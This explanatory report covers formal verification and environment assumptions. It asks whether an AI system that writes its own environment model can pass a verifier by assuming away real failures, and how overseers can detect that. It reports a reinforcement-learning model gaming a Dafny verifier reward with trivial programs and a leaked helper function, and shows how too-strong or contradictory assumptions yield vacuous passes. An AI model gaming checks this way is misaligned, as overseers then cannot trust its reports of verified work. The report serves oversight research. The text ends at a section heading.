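# Can an AI system pass formal verification by weakening the environment model it writes?

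## What a verifier checks, and what "weak" means for an environment model

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system behaves as its specification requires. A program called a verifier constructs the proof or checks one it is given. Testing tries a system on a sample of inputs, while a completed proof covers every input and sequence of events that the mathematical description allows. This makes verifiers attractive for checking the work of language models, which now write more code and hardware designs than people can review line by line.

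Formal verification needs a description of the system and a formal description of how its surroundings may behave, called the environment model. The surroundings might be the disk under a database, or the servers and tools an AI agent calls. The environment model can be a list of conditions (called assumptions), a state machine, or a program that stands in for the surroundings. The properties that the system must have whenever the assumptions hold are its guarantees. A verifier takes the environment model as given, so if the AI system being verified also writes that model, it could pass by describing surroundings that are easier than the real ones.

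The verifier proves that if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues write this implication as Ass → Gua in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), a paper on building systems automatically from their specifications. A system fails only if the assumptions are met and the guarantees are broken. Their example is a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, the system may stop serving every plane and still satisfy its specification.

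*FCP* (Shashank, 2026), a protocol for checking AI-written artifacts against the request behind them, defines satisfaction step by step over traces, which are records of a system's inputs and outputs over time. A system M satisfies the implication from assumptions A to a property φ, written M ⊨ (A ⇒ φ), if, for every trace of M and every step t, φ holds at t whenever A has held at all steps up to t. Once a trace violates an assumption, later violations of φ in that trace do not count against the system.

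### Preconditions and postconditions

For a single piece of code, the assumptions about its inputs are preconditions and the guarantees about its results are postconditions. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when Q ends. His worked example divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y until the remainder is smaller than y. He proves the result with the precondition "true", which places no condition on the inputs. If y = 0, the program subtracts zero forever, but the proof is still valid because R has to be true only if the program ends. Hoare warns that his rules don't prove that it will. He adds that the result holds only on a machine whose arithmetic obeys the axioms in the proof, so the computer is also part of the environment.

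Current tools mark preconditions and postconditions with keywords, such as "requires" and "ensures" in the Java Modeling Language. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) shows a contract that a language model wrote for a method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The precondition allows only the characters from "A" to "z" in the character table, which excludes "+" and "~" even though the method handles them correctly. The verifier accepts the contract.

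When the code is a small change to a large program, its environment includes the rest of the program. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) attaches proofs to fixes for 500 real software issues and summarizes each existing function that a fix calls with an axiom, a statement the verifier accepts without proof. One fix corrects a plotting library that cut off parts of a histogram. Its proof relies on an axiom that a function, in one of its modes, returns all the points of the plot in order. If the real function dropped a point, the verifier would still accept the proof, and part of the histogram would still be cut off. To guard against this, the construction procedure runs the real functions on many inputs and rejects any axiom they violate.

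### A milder opponent is a stronger assumption

From here on, this report uses "strong" and "weak" in their logical sense. Most people would say that an author who makes the environment a milder opponent has weakened the model, but in logic that edit makes the assumption stronger. *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2018) states the usual convention that one condition is weaker than another if the other implies it, so that it allows every behaviour the other allows and perhaps more. (GR(1) is a restricted form of specification that suits automatic construction.) "The server never fails" is therefore a strong assumption, and "the server fails at most half the time" is a weaker one.

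The direction matters because of the rule of consequence in Hoare's paper. If P{Q}R has a proof and S implies P, then S{Q}R also has a proof. An author whose proof fails can therefore keep strengthening the precondition by adding conditions, without breaking anything already proved. An assumption is too strong if it rules out something the real environment does, because the proof then doesn't cover that case. An assumption can also be too weak, allowing so much that this system, and perhaps any system, can't meet the guarantees.

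Guarantees work the opposite way, since a weaker one is easier to meet. At the extremes, any code verifies against "requires false", which no input satisfies, or "ensures true", which every result satisfies. *SpecRL* (2026), a method for training language models to write specifications, gives zero reward for both. Otherwise, an empty specification that verifies could outscore a serious attempt that does not, and a model in training might learn to write empty ones.

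### Properties over time

Preconditions suit programs that start, compute and stop. An operating system is supposed to keep running, and Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed describing such programs by the order of events in time. One of his specifications is that the system eventually grants every request. Temporal logic expresses this with a few operators, which apply to a condition p:

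- G p: p holds at every step ("always").
- F p: p holds now or at some later step ("eventually").
- X p: p holds at the next step.
- GF p: at every step, p holds then or still lies ahead, so p comes true again and again without end.

Pnueli's requirement then reads G(request → F grant).

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a property as a set of executions, and a program has the property if all its executions belong to the set. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Any execution that violates it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, and no finite stretch of execution can violate it, because the good thing may still happen later. Every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Hoare's P{Q}R is a safety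 property and termination is a liveness property, which is why the division program can satisfy its triple and still run for ever. Because a log is finite, it can prove that a system broke a safety property but not that it broke a liveness property.

### Moving files: 27 sequences of answers

Suppose an agent moves files from one place to another. It asks a server to copy a file and then deletes the original. The server answers each request in one of three ways: done, failed or timed out. To keep things simple, a timeout means that the server made no copy. The queue of files never runs out. There are two guarantees:

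- G(delete → copied): the agent never deletes a file without a copy. This is a safety property.
- G(start → F moved): the agent eventually finishes every move it starts. This is a liveness property.

A careless agent sends one request per file and deletes the original whatever the answer. A careful agent repeats the request until the answer is "done", and only then deletes the original. If the careless agent transfers three files, it can receive 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible sequences of answers, and in 26 of them it destroys at least one file.

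Now let the agent's author write the assumption about the server.

| Assumption | Sequences kept, of 27 | Careless agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | Fails | Safe, but may never finish |
| "Done" comes again and again | 27 | Fails | Passes |
| Any three answers in a row include a "done" | 19 | Fails | Passes |
| Every request succeeds | 1 | Passes | Passes |
| A contradiction | 0 | Passes | Passes |

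The assumption "every request succeeds", or G(request → X done), leaves the verifier only one sequence to check, and the careless agent behaves perfectly in it. The proof is correct but useless to anyone whose server sometimes fails. No less restrictive assumption would let the careless agent pass, because it passes only if all 26 other sequences are excluded. "Every request succeeds" is therefore this agent's weakest assumption, the condition met by exactly those environments in which the guarantees hold.

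If the model's assumptions contradict each other, every agent passes. Suppose the model includes the assumptions that the server answers "done" to the first request and that it never answers "done". No sequence satisfies both, so the verifier has nothing to check, and even an agent that deletes every file without sending a request passes. This is a vacuous pass, a successful verification that gives no information about the system.

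Some specifications can't be met without assumptions about the environment. If the server may answer "failed" for ever, an agent must either delete a file it has not copied or leave the move unfinished. The specification is then unrealizable, which means that no system can meet it against every behaviour the environment may show. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) describe the same problem in specifying hardware. In a simplified version of one design, the system must eventually grant every request, but it may not grant anything in the step after a "cancel" signal. An environment that sends "cancel" all the time defeats every implementation. Assuming G(¬cancel), that the signal never comes, removes the problem, but a system built on that assumption would ignore "cancel". They therefore look for weaker assumptions that still make the specification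 realizable.

For the file agent, assuming GF done is sufficient, meaning that the server answers "done" infinitely often. An agent can break this assumption itself if it stops asking. The assumption excludes none of the 27 sequences, because a "done" may still come after three failures, but it lets the careful agent finish every move. It does not help the careless agent. Some assumption is therefore legitimate here, and only the choice of assumption is open to dispute.

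Counting the sequences an assumption permits gives a rough guide to its strength, which helps when neither of two assumptions implies the other. For example, "no request times out" permits 8 sequences and "the first request succeeds" permits 9. Cavezza and colleagues also compare such conditions by how many finite sequences they permit as the length grows, though they need a finer measure for GF conditions. A count doesn't measure how likely an assumption is to hold. If each request independently succeeds 99% of the time, "every request succeeds" holds for three requests 97% of the time and looks harmless, but it holds for a thousand requests only about once in 23,000 attempts.

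### Whether it can happen, whether it does, and whether models intend it

The file example shows by logic alone that a bad system can pass verification because of the environment model that comes with it. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models actually produce such passes. Even if they do, it doesn't follow that they do so on purpose.

*claimcheck* (2026), which introduces a tool for comparing specifications with plain-language requirements, points out that a verifier receives the specification but not the requirement behind it, so it cannot detect a mismatch between the two. In the paper's sample of programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, every specification labelled defective still passed verification.

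Models do write such specifications. Shashank had Claude Sonnet models write formal properties for four hardware designs. Anyone who trusted every property the prover passed would have certified 56 of 244 violated requirements (23%) as met. For one design, a queue of fixed capacity, a model turned the usage rule "the producer shall not push while full" into an assumption. This assumption made two of the model's own properties vacuous, even though an environment can always obey the rule.

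Most of the larger counts concern weak guarantees. Misu and colleagues found that 3,395 of 14,936 verified specifications, the great majority of them from language models, had no postcondition. Ma and colleagues audited specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for real software issues, and 56% passed. The most common fault was constraining only part of the required behaviour. These figures show that models often write faulty specifications, but they don't count too-strong assumptions separately. The two individual cases show that a too-strong assumption can be one of the faults.

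Those same two cases look like ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate ones. The model that wrote the queue assumption had no access to the design, so it could not have fitted the assumption to a flaw there. The precondition that excluded "+" and "~" did not help the proof, because the contract also verifies without it.

Training can also produce undeserved passes without the model having a motive. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that earned reward whenever a Dafny verifier accepted its code. Some training tasks had trivial contracts, which the model satisfied with programs that always return the same value. Other tasks contained a leaked helper function that already gave the answer, and the model called it. According to the paper, the reward "optimized exactly the formal objective it was given". The model had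 not written those contracts, so it exploited a loose specification rather than creating one.

To show that the weakening was deliberate, one would want to see assumptions that exclude only the inputs on which the AI system's own code fails, and that disappear when the code is correct.

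## What an assume-guarantee proof says about the real environment

A proof that a system works under an assumption applies to the real environment only if the real environment satisfies that assumption. Verification researchers write this as a rule with two premises. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, use ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ to mean that any system that contains M and satisfies the assumption A also has the property P. For a system M and its environment E, the rule is:

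- System premise: ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩. M has the property P in any surroundings that satisfy A.
- Environment premise: ⟨true⟩ E ⟨A⟩. E satisfies A, with no further conditions.
- Conclusion: ⟨true⟩ M ‖ E ⟨P⟩. M and E running together have the property P.

The rule is easy to prove if M, E, A and P are sets of possible runs, as in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007). The system premise then means that M ∩ A ⊆ P, and the environment premise that E ⊆ A. When M and E run together, only runs in M ∩ E can happen, and M ∩ E ⊆ M ∩ A ⊆ P.

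Proving the environment premise is called discharging the assumption. An AI system that writes both its code and its environment model gives the verifier M, A and P, and a pass proves only the system premise. The careless file agent passes under the assumption "every request succeeds", but nobody has yet shown that every request to the server does succeed.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, draw the same distinction for machines under software control, such as cars and aircraft. Their formula is (m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G), where m is a model of the machine, x is the data engineers used at design time, w is the real machine, e is its real surroundings, and u is all four together. Ĝ is a guarantee about the model, and G is the corresponding claim about the machine. A is an assumption, for example that the data the machine meets in use follows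 the same distribution as x. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers and report that authors rarely state them precisely enough to test, so human authors also often leave the premise about the environment unverified.

### Why the verdict cannot reveal a false assumption

A verifier's verdict and proof depend only on M, A and P. Suppose the careless agent could be used with either of two servers, a reliable one that answers "done" to every request and an unreliable one that fails one request in ten. The assumption "every request succeeds" is true of the reliable server and false of the unreliable one. The agent's author submits the same three texts in both cases, so the verifier returns the same result. An overseer therefore can't tell from the verdict or the proof which server the agent will use.

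This argument applies to any assumption that some environments satisfy and others violate. A contradictory assumption is different because no environment satisfies it, and one can show this from its text alone. "Every request succeeds" is consistent, so one has to know something about the server to tell whether it is true.

To discharge the assumption, the verifier also needs a description of the server. The server's source code would be a good one, although the check would still rely on the compiler and the hardware. If the AI system writes the description too, the problem remains, because the verdict doesn't depend on whether the description matches the server. Adding formal models can't solve this unless somebody also gets evidence about the real server.

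### The weakest assumption

An overseer can still find out how much a system needs to assume, and can do so without reading the author's environment model. Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer (2002), in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, give an algorithm that takes a component M and a property P and returns one of three answers. Either M satisfies P in every environment, or M violates P in every environment, or M satisfies P in some environments only, and the algorithm generates the weakest assumption, A_w. For every environment E,

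E ⊨ A_w if and only if E ‖ M ⊨ P.

The algorithm works on finite state machines whose transitions carry the names of actions:

1. Combine M with a state machine for P that has an added error state, to which every forbidden action leads. Hide the actions that are internal to M, because the environment has no control over them. If no path leads to the error state, M satisfies P in every environment.
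2. Work backwards from the error state. If M can get from some state to the error state by hidden actions alone, no environment can stop it, so treat that state as an error as well. If the starting state becomes an error, no environment can make M safe.
3. Make the machine deterministic, so that each sequence of environment actions leads to a single state. If a sequence might lead to an error, count it as an error. Where M never takes part in some action, add a transition to a state that permits everything, since that action can do no harm. Then delete the error state. The machine that remains is A_w.

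In the paper's example, a component takes a lock before it changes a shared variable and releases the lock afterwards. The property is that the component and its environment never use the variable at the same time. The algorithm returns the assumption that the environment also takes the lock first.

For the file agents, we consider only the safety guarantee and treat deletion as an internal action. After the answer "failed" or "timed out", the careless agent deletes the original, which leads to the error state. The server can't prevent the deletion, so step 2 turns the state after "failed" into an error. Only "done" remains, so the algorithm permits the same 1 of 27 sequences as before. The careful agent asks again after a failure and never reaches the error state, so the algorithm stops at step 1 and permits all 27 sequences.

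This calculation doesn't use the author's assumption A, so the author gains nothing by strengthening it. An overseer can discard A and show A_w to someone who knows the server. In the careless agent's case, A_w would require the server to answer "done" every time, and that person would probably object. Giannakopoulou and colleagues also treat some results as signs that something is wrong with the component, for example when it is safe only if its environment holds a lock for ever. Somebody still has to establish the environment premise, which is that the server satisfies A_w.

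Giannakopoulou and colleagues tried the algorithm on software for K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA. One component, which monitored conditions during a plan, had 426 states when combined with its locks and the property. Minimization reduced these to 18, and the final assumption had 12. They expected the assumption to require the environment to take the lock before using a shared variable. The computed assumption was weaker, because it also permitted behaviour that this component would never let happen. The weaker assumption is correct, but it suggests that a computed assumption may be harder to read than one an engineer would write.

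The algorithm handles only safety properties. It can't compute the assumption that the careful agent needs in order to finish its moves.

### Learning an assumption from failed attempts

The 2002 algorithm gives no result if it runs out of memory before the end. Cobleigh and colleagues build the assumption up gradually with L*, an algorithm that learns a state machine by asking questions about it. Some questions are whether a particular sequence of actions belongs to the machine's behaviour. To answer them, a model checker (a program that explores all the states a system can reach) tries the sequence on M and reports whether P survives. When L* has enough answers, it proposes a complete assumption, and the model checker tests it in two stages:

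- It checks ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩. If this fails, the assumption is too weak, and L* uses the failing sequence to strengthen it.
- If M passes, it checks ⟨true⟩ E ⟨A⟩ on a model of the environment. If this succeeds too, P holds for M and E together. If it fails, the model checker has found a sequence that E can produce and A forbids, and it tries that sequence on M. If M violates P, the fault is real. If M doesn't, the assumption was stronger than necessary, and L* weakens it.

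An overseer can use that last test even without L*. If the server's log contains a "failed" answer, which the author's assumption ruled out, the overseer can replay that answer to the agent. The careful agent asks again, so the false assumption did no harm, but the careless agent deletes the file.

In a small worked example, a component called Input receives an item, sends it to a component called Output and waits for an acknowledgement. The property is that inputs and outputs alternate. The first proposed assumption lets Output acknowledge an item without producing it, and the model checker finds that Input then accepts a second item too early. The second assumption rules this out, and Output satisfies it. The researchers then replace Output with a version that can accept several items before producing anything. This version violates the assumption, but inputs and outputs still alternate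 because Input never sends a second item before an acknowledgement. After two more rounds, L* finds the weakest assumption.

If the weakest assumption has n states, L* proposes at most n − 1 wrong assumptions. It often stops sooner, because a stronger assumption may be enough for the proof. On the K9 software, it proposed assumptions with 1, 2, 3 and 5 states. The last was strong enough for the monitoring component, but the rest of the software violated it, and replaying the violation exposed a real fault. The largest check covered 464 states, compared with 3,630 for a direct check of the whole system. This saved memory, but learning took 8.639 seconds and the direct check took 0.535 seconds.

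The 2002 paper had reported that the same part of the rover's design satisfied the assumption for a property with the same wording. Neither paper names the variable, so the checks may have involved different variables or different versions of the design. Either way, the result of discharging an assumption is only as reliable as the description of the environment used.

### Comparing a contract with a fixed reference

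Both algorithms need a model of the system. An overseer without one can instead fix the assumptions (A) and guarantees (G) in advance and compare the author's version with them. Engineers call the pair (A, G) a contract. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) recommend contracts to carmakers and other firms that buy parts from many suppliers. They write that projects often go wrong because a specification omits the conditions of use, such as how the surroundings can fail and how often.

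According to the 2007 paper by Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, a supplier can safely replace the agreed contract (A, G) with another, (A′, G′), if the replacement weakens the assumption and strengthens the guarantee, so that A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G. Any system M that satisfies the replacement then also satisfies the original, because M ∩ A ⊆ M ∩ A′ ⊆ G′ ⊆ G. This is Hoare's rule of consequence for whole runs. The condition is still standard, and *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) uses it under the name "refinement".

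Suppose the reference contract for the file agent assumes that "done" comes again and again, but the author submits a contract that assumes every request succeeds. The comparison fails because the reference permits a server that fails once and then always succeeds, and the submitted contract excludes it. The comparison produces the excluded behaviour as evidence, so the overseer doesn't need to look at the agent's code. The comparison also catches a contract with an impossible assumption and an empty guarantee, because such a contract refines only a reference that is equally empty.

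*A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) points out that a program can make this comparison only if it can decide whether one set of runs contains another. A program can decide this for finite state machines. A failed comparison doesn't prove that the system is bad. The careful agent might come with the same needlessly strong assumption, and the overseer would then reject its contract even though the agent satisfies the reference. Verifying the agent directly against the reference contract would show that it does. If the reference itself assumes too much, neither check will reveal the error.

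Giving a system several contracts helps keep a strong assumption from applying to guarantees that don't need it. Benveniste and colleagues describe a control unit and a monitoring unit, either of which may fail. One contract guarantees the normal output, assuming the control unit works. Another rules out a dangerous output, assuming the monitoring unit works. Together they assume only that the two units don't both fail. The careful file agent needs an assumption only for its guarantee about finishing moves. If an author puts the safety guarantee under the same assumption, it needlessly lapses whenever that assumption fails.

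### Two components that rely on each other

The basic rule requires E to satisfy A unconditionally. Often, though, the environment contains another component, perhaps another AI agent, that makes assumptions of its own. Using each component's guarantee to discharge the other's assumption is circular and can be unsound.

Suppose the file agent starts copying once the server has opened a connection, and the server opens a connection once the agent has started copying. Both of these statements are true:

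- ⟨F open⟩ Agent ⟨F copy⟩
- ⟨F copy⟩ Server ⟨F open⟩

The agent and the server each wait for the other, so the agent never copies and the server never opens a connection. If the two guarantees could discharge each other's assumptions, we would wrongly conclude that both events eventually happen. The 2007 paper's rule for combining contracts avoids this mistake by first rewriting each guarantee to include its condition, as "if the server opens, the agent copies" and "if the agent copies, the server opens". These imply only that both events happen or neither does.

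Circular reasoning can work for safety properties if it advances one step at a time. Suppose the agent controls a value x, the server controls a value y, and each guarantees that its own value stays 0 as long as the other's has been 0. If each copies the other's current value, both guarantees hold, but x and y can both be 1 from the start. If the server instead starts at 0 and then copies the agent's previous value, the delay makes the argument an ordinary induction. The value y is 0 at the first step, so x is 0 at the first step, so y is 0 at the second step, and so on.

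For liveness, the delay alone isn't enough, because an event that must happen "eventually" has no fixed step at which to start the induction. One remedy is to remove one of the conditions, for example by having the server open a connection within ten steps whatever the agent does. Another is to number the events. If the first connection depends on nothing and each later one depends only on the copy before it, induction over the numbers shows that every connection opens.

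### Size, learned components and the interface

The number of states grows quickly when components run together, so ten components with ten states each can have up to ten billion combined states. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, found that success in splitting up a system depended critically on building suitable simplified models of the parts. *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008) tried every way of dividing a set of systems in two, with automatically generated assumptions. The method could verify larger systems than a check of the whole in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. Computing the weakest assumption adds to the work, because making a machine deterministic can increase its size exponentially. These results weaken the case for using assume-guarantee reasoning to save effort. They matter less to an overseer who wants a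 result that doesn't depend on the author's assumption, as long as the system is small enough.

Neural networks are a more serious obstacle. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes assumptions and guarantees as a basic pattern in specifications, but applying it to a learned component requires a formal account of what the component does. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) lists three approaches for systems that use a network to interpret sensor data: verifying the network itself, writing a contract around it, or replacing it with a probabilistic model. According to the paper, direct verification works only for networks of modest size, and realistic sensors are hard to model. Li and colleagues found that papers rarely state their assumptions about neural components.

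*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) deals with the environment premise more directly. It represents a vision system's errors as ranges of probabilities and proves a safety guarantee from them. It then measures how well those ranges fit a new environment and lowers the guarantee if they probably don't fit. This gives an overseer a weaker statement than a proof, but one that can be revised using evidence about the actual environment.

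Nobody has a usable formal model of a large language model that acts as an agent, so an overseer can't compute its weakest assumption. The method does apply to ordinary code that a language model writes, and to a small program that sits between an agent and the file system and blocks all deletions until the server has returned "done". In the second case, the language model is part of the program's environment, and the safety proof needs no assumption about how the language model behaves.

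All these methods depend on the interface, the list of actions that the system and its environment can exchange. Suppose the careless agent's author leaves "failed" and "timed out" off the list. The server in the model can then answer only "done", and the algorithm for the weakest assumption reports that the agent is safe in every environment. The author has moved the false assumption into the interface, so comparing assumptions will not reveal it. Even the careful agent's result, 27 sequences out of 27, depends on "done" meaning that a copy exists. If the server answers "done" and then loses the copy, the agent still deletes the original.

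## Algorithms that compute or repair environment assumptions

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a system from its specification. There is no finished system to examine at the start, so any missing assumption has to be derived from the specification itself. Researchers have written algorithms that find such assumptions. These algorithms openly change the environment model until the check succeeds, which an AI author might also do without anyone noticing.

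### Synthesis as a game

A synthesis algorithm treats the specification as a game that goes on forever. At every step, the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. The system wins if the resulting sequence satisfies the specification, so a specification is realizable if the system has a winning strategy. If it has none, the environment has a strategy that defeats every system, called a counterstrategy. In the file example, one counterstrategy is to answer "failed" every time.

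The usual remedy for an unrealizable specification is to add an environment assumption. As Alur, Moarref and Topcu explain in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013), designers often have only a rough model of the environment at this stage and easily miss a condition, which leaves the existing assumptions too weak. But a specification can also be unrealizable because two of its guarantees conflict, and a tool that only adds assumptions will treat both cases the same way.

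Deciding whether a specification in unrestricted temporal logic is realizable can take time doubly exponential in the specification's length. Deciding this for GR(1) specifications is much faster, taking time polynomial in the size of the game. Their assumptions and guarantees take three forms: conditions on the starting state, invariants such as G(p → X q) that constrain each step, and fairness conditions such as GF p.

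### Requests, grants and the "cancel" signal

The hardware example of Chatterjee and colleagues shows how much depends on the exact wording of an assumption. The environment controls the signals "req" and "cancel", and the system controls "grant". There are two guarantees:

- G(req → XF grant): a grant follows every request at some later step.
- G((cancel ∨ grant) → X ¬grant): the system never grants in the step after a "cancel" or another grant.

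The paper considers several assumptions that would stop the environment from winning by always sending "cancel".

| Assumption | Meaning | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬cancel | "Cancel" never comes | Yes |
| GF ¬cancel | "Cancel" is off again and again | Yes |
| G(req → F ¬cancel) | "Cancel" is off during each request or at some later step | No |
| G(req → XF ¬cancel) | "Cancel" is off at some step after each request | Yes |
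| G(req → XF(¬cancel ∨ grant)) | After each request, "cancel" is off at some step or a grant comes | Yes |

GF ¬cancel is much milder than forbidding "cancel" altogether, but it still constrains the environment when nobody has requested anything. G(req → F ¬cancel) avoids that, but it is too weak for the system to win. In this game the system has to choose its output before it sees the inputs of the same step. Suppose a request arrives while "cancel" is off, which satisfies the assumption at once. If the system doesn't grant in the next step, the environment sends "cancel" from then on and the request stays unanswered. If the system does grant, the environment makes a second request during the grant, again with "cancel" off, and then sends "cancel" from then on. The second request stays unanswered because the system can't grant in two consecutive steps and "cancel" blocks every later grant.

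A single X closes the gap by requiring "cancel" to be off after the request, and a human reviewer could easily overlook that letter. None of the answers in the table shows whether the real device ever turns "cancel" off.

### Conditions on an assumption

Chatterjee and colleagues ask for three things:

- The assumption is sufficient, so that some system can meet the guarantees whenever the environment satisfies it.
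- The environment can satisfy it whatever the system does.
- It restricts the environment as little as possible, so that no sufficient assumption allows everything it allows and more.

Sufficiency alone is very easy to achieve. A contradiction is sufficient. So is the specification itself, as Brenguier points out in *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2018), because assuming that the specification holds leaves the system with nothing to do. For the file agent, this would mean assuming that no file is ever lost. Requiring that the environment can satisfy the assumption rules out both, because no environment can satisfy a contradiction and no server can stop an agent from deleting an uncopied file. This requirement also excludes assumptions that a system could break on purpose, which the next section covers.

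The third condition is harder to apply because there may be no single weakest assumption. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with two inputs, in₁ and in₂, and one output. The system must either keep the output on until in₁ arrives or keep it off until in₂ arrives. If we assume that in₁ eventually arrives, the system can keep the output on. If we assume that in₂ eventually arrives, it can keep the output off. But if we assume only that one of them will arrive, the system must choose before it knows which, and the environment can then send only the other. An agent has the same problem if it must choose between two servers before it knows which will respond. Assuming that a particular server is reliable is enough, but assuming that at least one is reliable isn't, and neither server's reliability implies the other's. Brenguier shows that a specification can even have infinitely many sufficient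 assumptions that can't be weakened further.

A weaker assumption isn't always better either, because it can leave the system less freedom. In another of the 2008 examples, the output must come on in the step after an input, but never in two consecutive steps. The natural assumption is that the input never comes twice in a row. One can weaken it by also allowing every sequence in which the output comes on after a step without input. The weaker assumption is still sufficient, but only for a system that never turns its output on unless an input has just arrived.

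### Forbidden moves and fair moves

Chatterjee and colleagues compute an assumption from the game graph, in which each state is a situation and each edge is a move by one of the players. Their algorithm has two steps:

1. Find all the states from which the two players could still satisfy the specification by cooperating. Forbid every environment move that leads out of this region.
2. Require the environment to be fair with its remaining moves. If play returns to a state for ever, the environment must take each fair move from that state again and again. Then drop this requirement for one move at a time, as long as the system can still win.

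In the file example, step 1 forbids nothing, because the agent can always ask again after a "failed" or a timeout. Step 2 keeps the fairness requirement only for "done". The resulting assumption is that if the agent keeps asking, the server answers "done" again and again. This is slightly weaker than GF done, and an agent can't violate it by no longer asking. The algorithm doesn't need to assume that every request succeeds, because a careful agent doesn't rely on that.

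Step 1 takes polynomial time. Finding the smallest set of fair moves is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known, so step 2 finds a set from which it can't remove any single move. To test a set, the algorithm replaces the environment's choice at those states with a random one, since a random choice repeated forever takes every move infinitely often with probability 1. These tests take polynomial time if the goal is to reach certain states infinitely often. For more general goals, the best bound in the paper is NP ∩ coNP. Building the graph from a temporal formula can take far more computation than either step.

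The 2008 paper also claims that there is a unique smallest set of moves to forbid. Brenguier gives a counterexample in which the system first picks one of two outputs and the environment must answer with the matching input. Forbidding the wrong answer to either output is enough, because the system can then pick that output. There are therefore two smallest sets, but the algorithm forbids the wrong answers to both outputs. If an agent can choose between two servers, the algorithm could similarly assume that both behave well when the agent needs only one of them to.

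For the "cancel" example, the algorithm produced a state machine that Chatterjee and colleagues couldn't express as a temporal formula. Alur and colleagues object that such an assumption may be hard for users to understand and may not match what the designer intended. This also makes oversight harder, because someone who knows the device has to understand an assumption to judge whether it is true.

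### Repair by counterstrategy

Most later work adds short GR(1) formulas one at a time:

1. Check whether the specification is realizable, and stop if it is.
2. If it isn't, compute a counterstrategy.
3. Find formulas that hold whenever the environment plays the counterstrategy. The negation of each is a candidate assumption that excludes it.
4. Discard any candidate that contradicts the existing assumptions.
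5. Add one of the remaining candidates and return to step 1. If none leads to a realizable specification, try combinations.

The methods differ mainly in step 3. Li, Dworkin and Seshia (2011) have the user write templates with blanks for the signals. Alur and colleagues derive the patterns from the counterstrategy, so the user only selects which signals may appear in them. *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (Cavezza and Alrajeh, 2017) removes that choice too. Its method takes one play of the counterstrategy and computes an interpolant, a formula that follows from the environment's behaviour in that play and contradicts the guarantees. The interpolant explains the failure, and negating it gives the new assumptions.

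Alur and colleagues illustrate the loop with an extended version of the request example. "Cancel" becomes "clear", and the system has a second output, "valid", which it must never turn on while "clear" is on. The system must also give a valid grant again and again. The first counterstrategy keeps "req" and "clear" on all the time. One candidate assumption, GF ¬req, excludes this counterstrategy but does not address the cause, and the next counterstrategy varies "req" while "clear" stays on.

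Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019), in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*, continue from there. Their search first tries GF ¬clear. This isn't enough, because a valid grant needs two consecutive steps without "clear" and the environment can turn the signal on at every other step. The search then adds G(¬valid → X ¬clear), so that "clear" never comes right after a step in which "valid" was off. This makes the specification realizable, because a system can keep "valid" off for two steps, which under the assumption keeps "clear" off in the step after each, and then give a valid grant. It's hard to see why a real client would behave like this. Assuming that "clear" is off for two consecutive steps infinitely often would also be enough and seems easier to believe.

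Cavezza and Alrajeh tested their method on a lift and on a communication bus with two, four or eight devices. For the bus, they took working specifications and removed the assumption that the bus is ready again and again.

| Specification | Inputs | Outputs | Guarantees | Most rounds needed | Repairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 3 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Bus, 2 devices | 7 | 16 | 66 | 3 | 17 |
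| Bus, 4 devices | 11 | 23 | 97 | 2 | 8 |
| Bus, 8 devices | 19 | 36 | 157 | 7 | 80 |

These numbers are far below the theoretical limit on the number of rounds, which grows doubly exponentially with the number of signals. For every version of the bus, the method found repairs related to the missing assumption. One repair assumed that the bus is ready at least every second step. This is stronger than the original assumption, because a bus that sometimes needs three steps would satisfy the original but violate the repair.

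The lift must visit every floor again and again but may move only when somebody has pressed a button, so it can't comply if nobody ever does. Two of the three repairs add an assumption that people keep pressing buttons, either again and again or after at most one idle step. The third adds an assumption that somebody is pressing a button at the start, which contradicts an existing assumption that nobody is, so the specification passes vacuously. An engineer might instead drop the requirement that an unused lift visit every floor, but the loop never changes a guarantee.

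Repeated repair also accumulates assumptions that are no longer needed. In the "clear" example, GF ¬clear becomes redundant once the search has added the invariant. The 2019 paper's algorithm records which counterstrategies each assumption excludes and deletes any assumption whose counterstrategies the others also exclude. Cavezza and colleagues ran searches with and without this step for 24 hours on each of six specifications. For a robot that sorts Lego pieces, the step reduced the most common length of a repair from five assumptions to one, and 26 of the 28 repairs found without it contained redundant assumptions. For the bus with eight devices, however, the search found ten repairs without the step and none with it.

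### Realizable does not mean true

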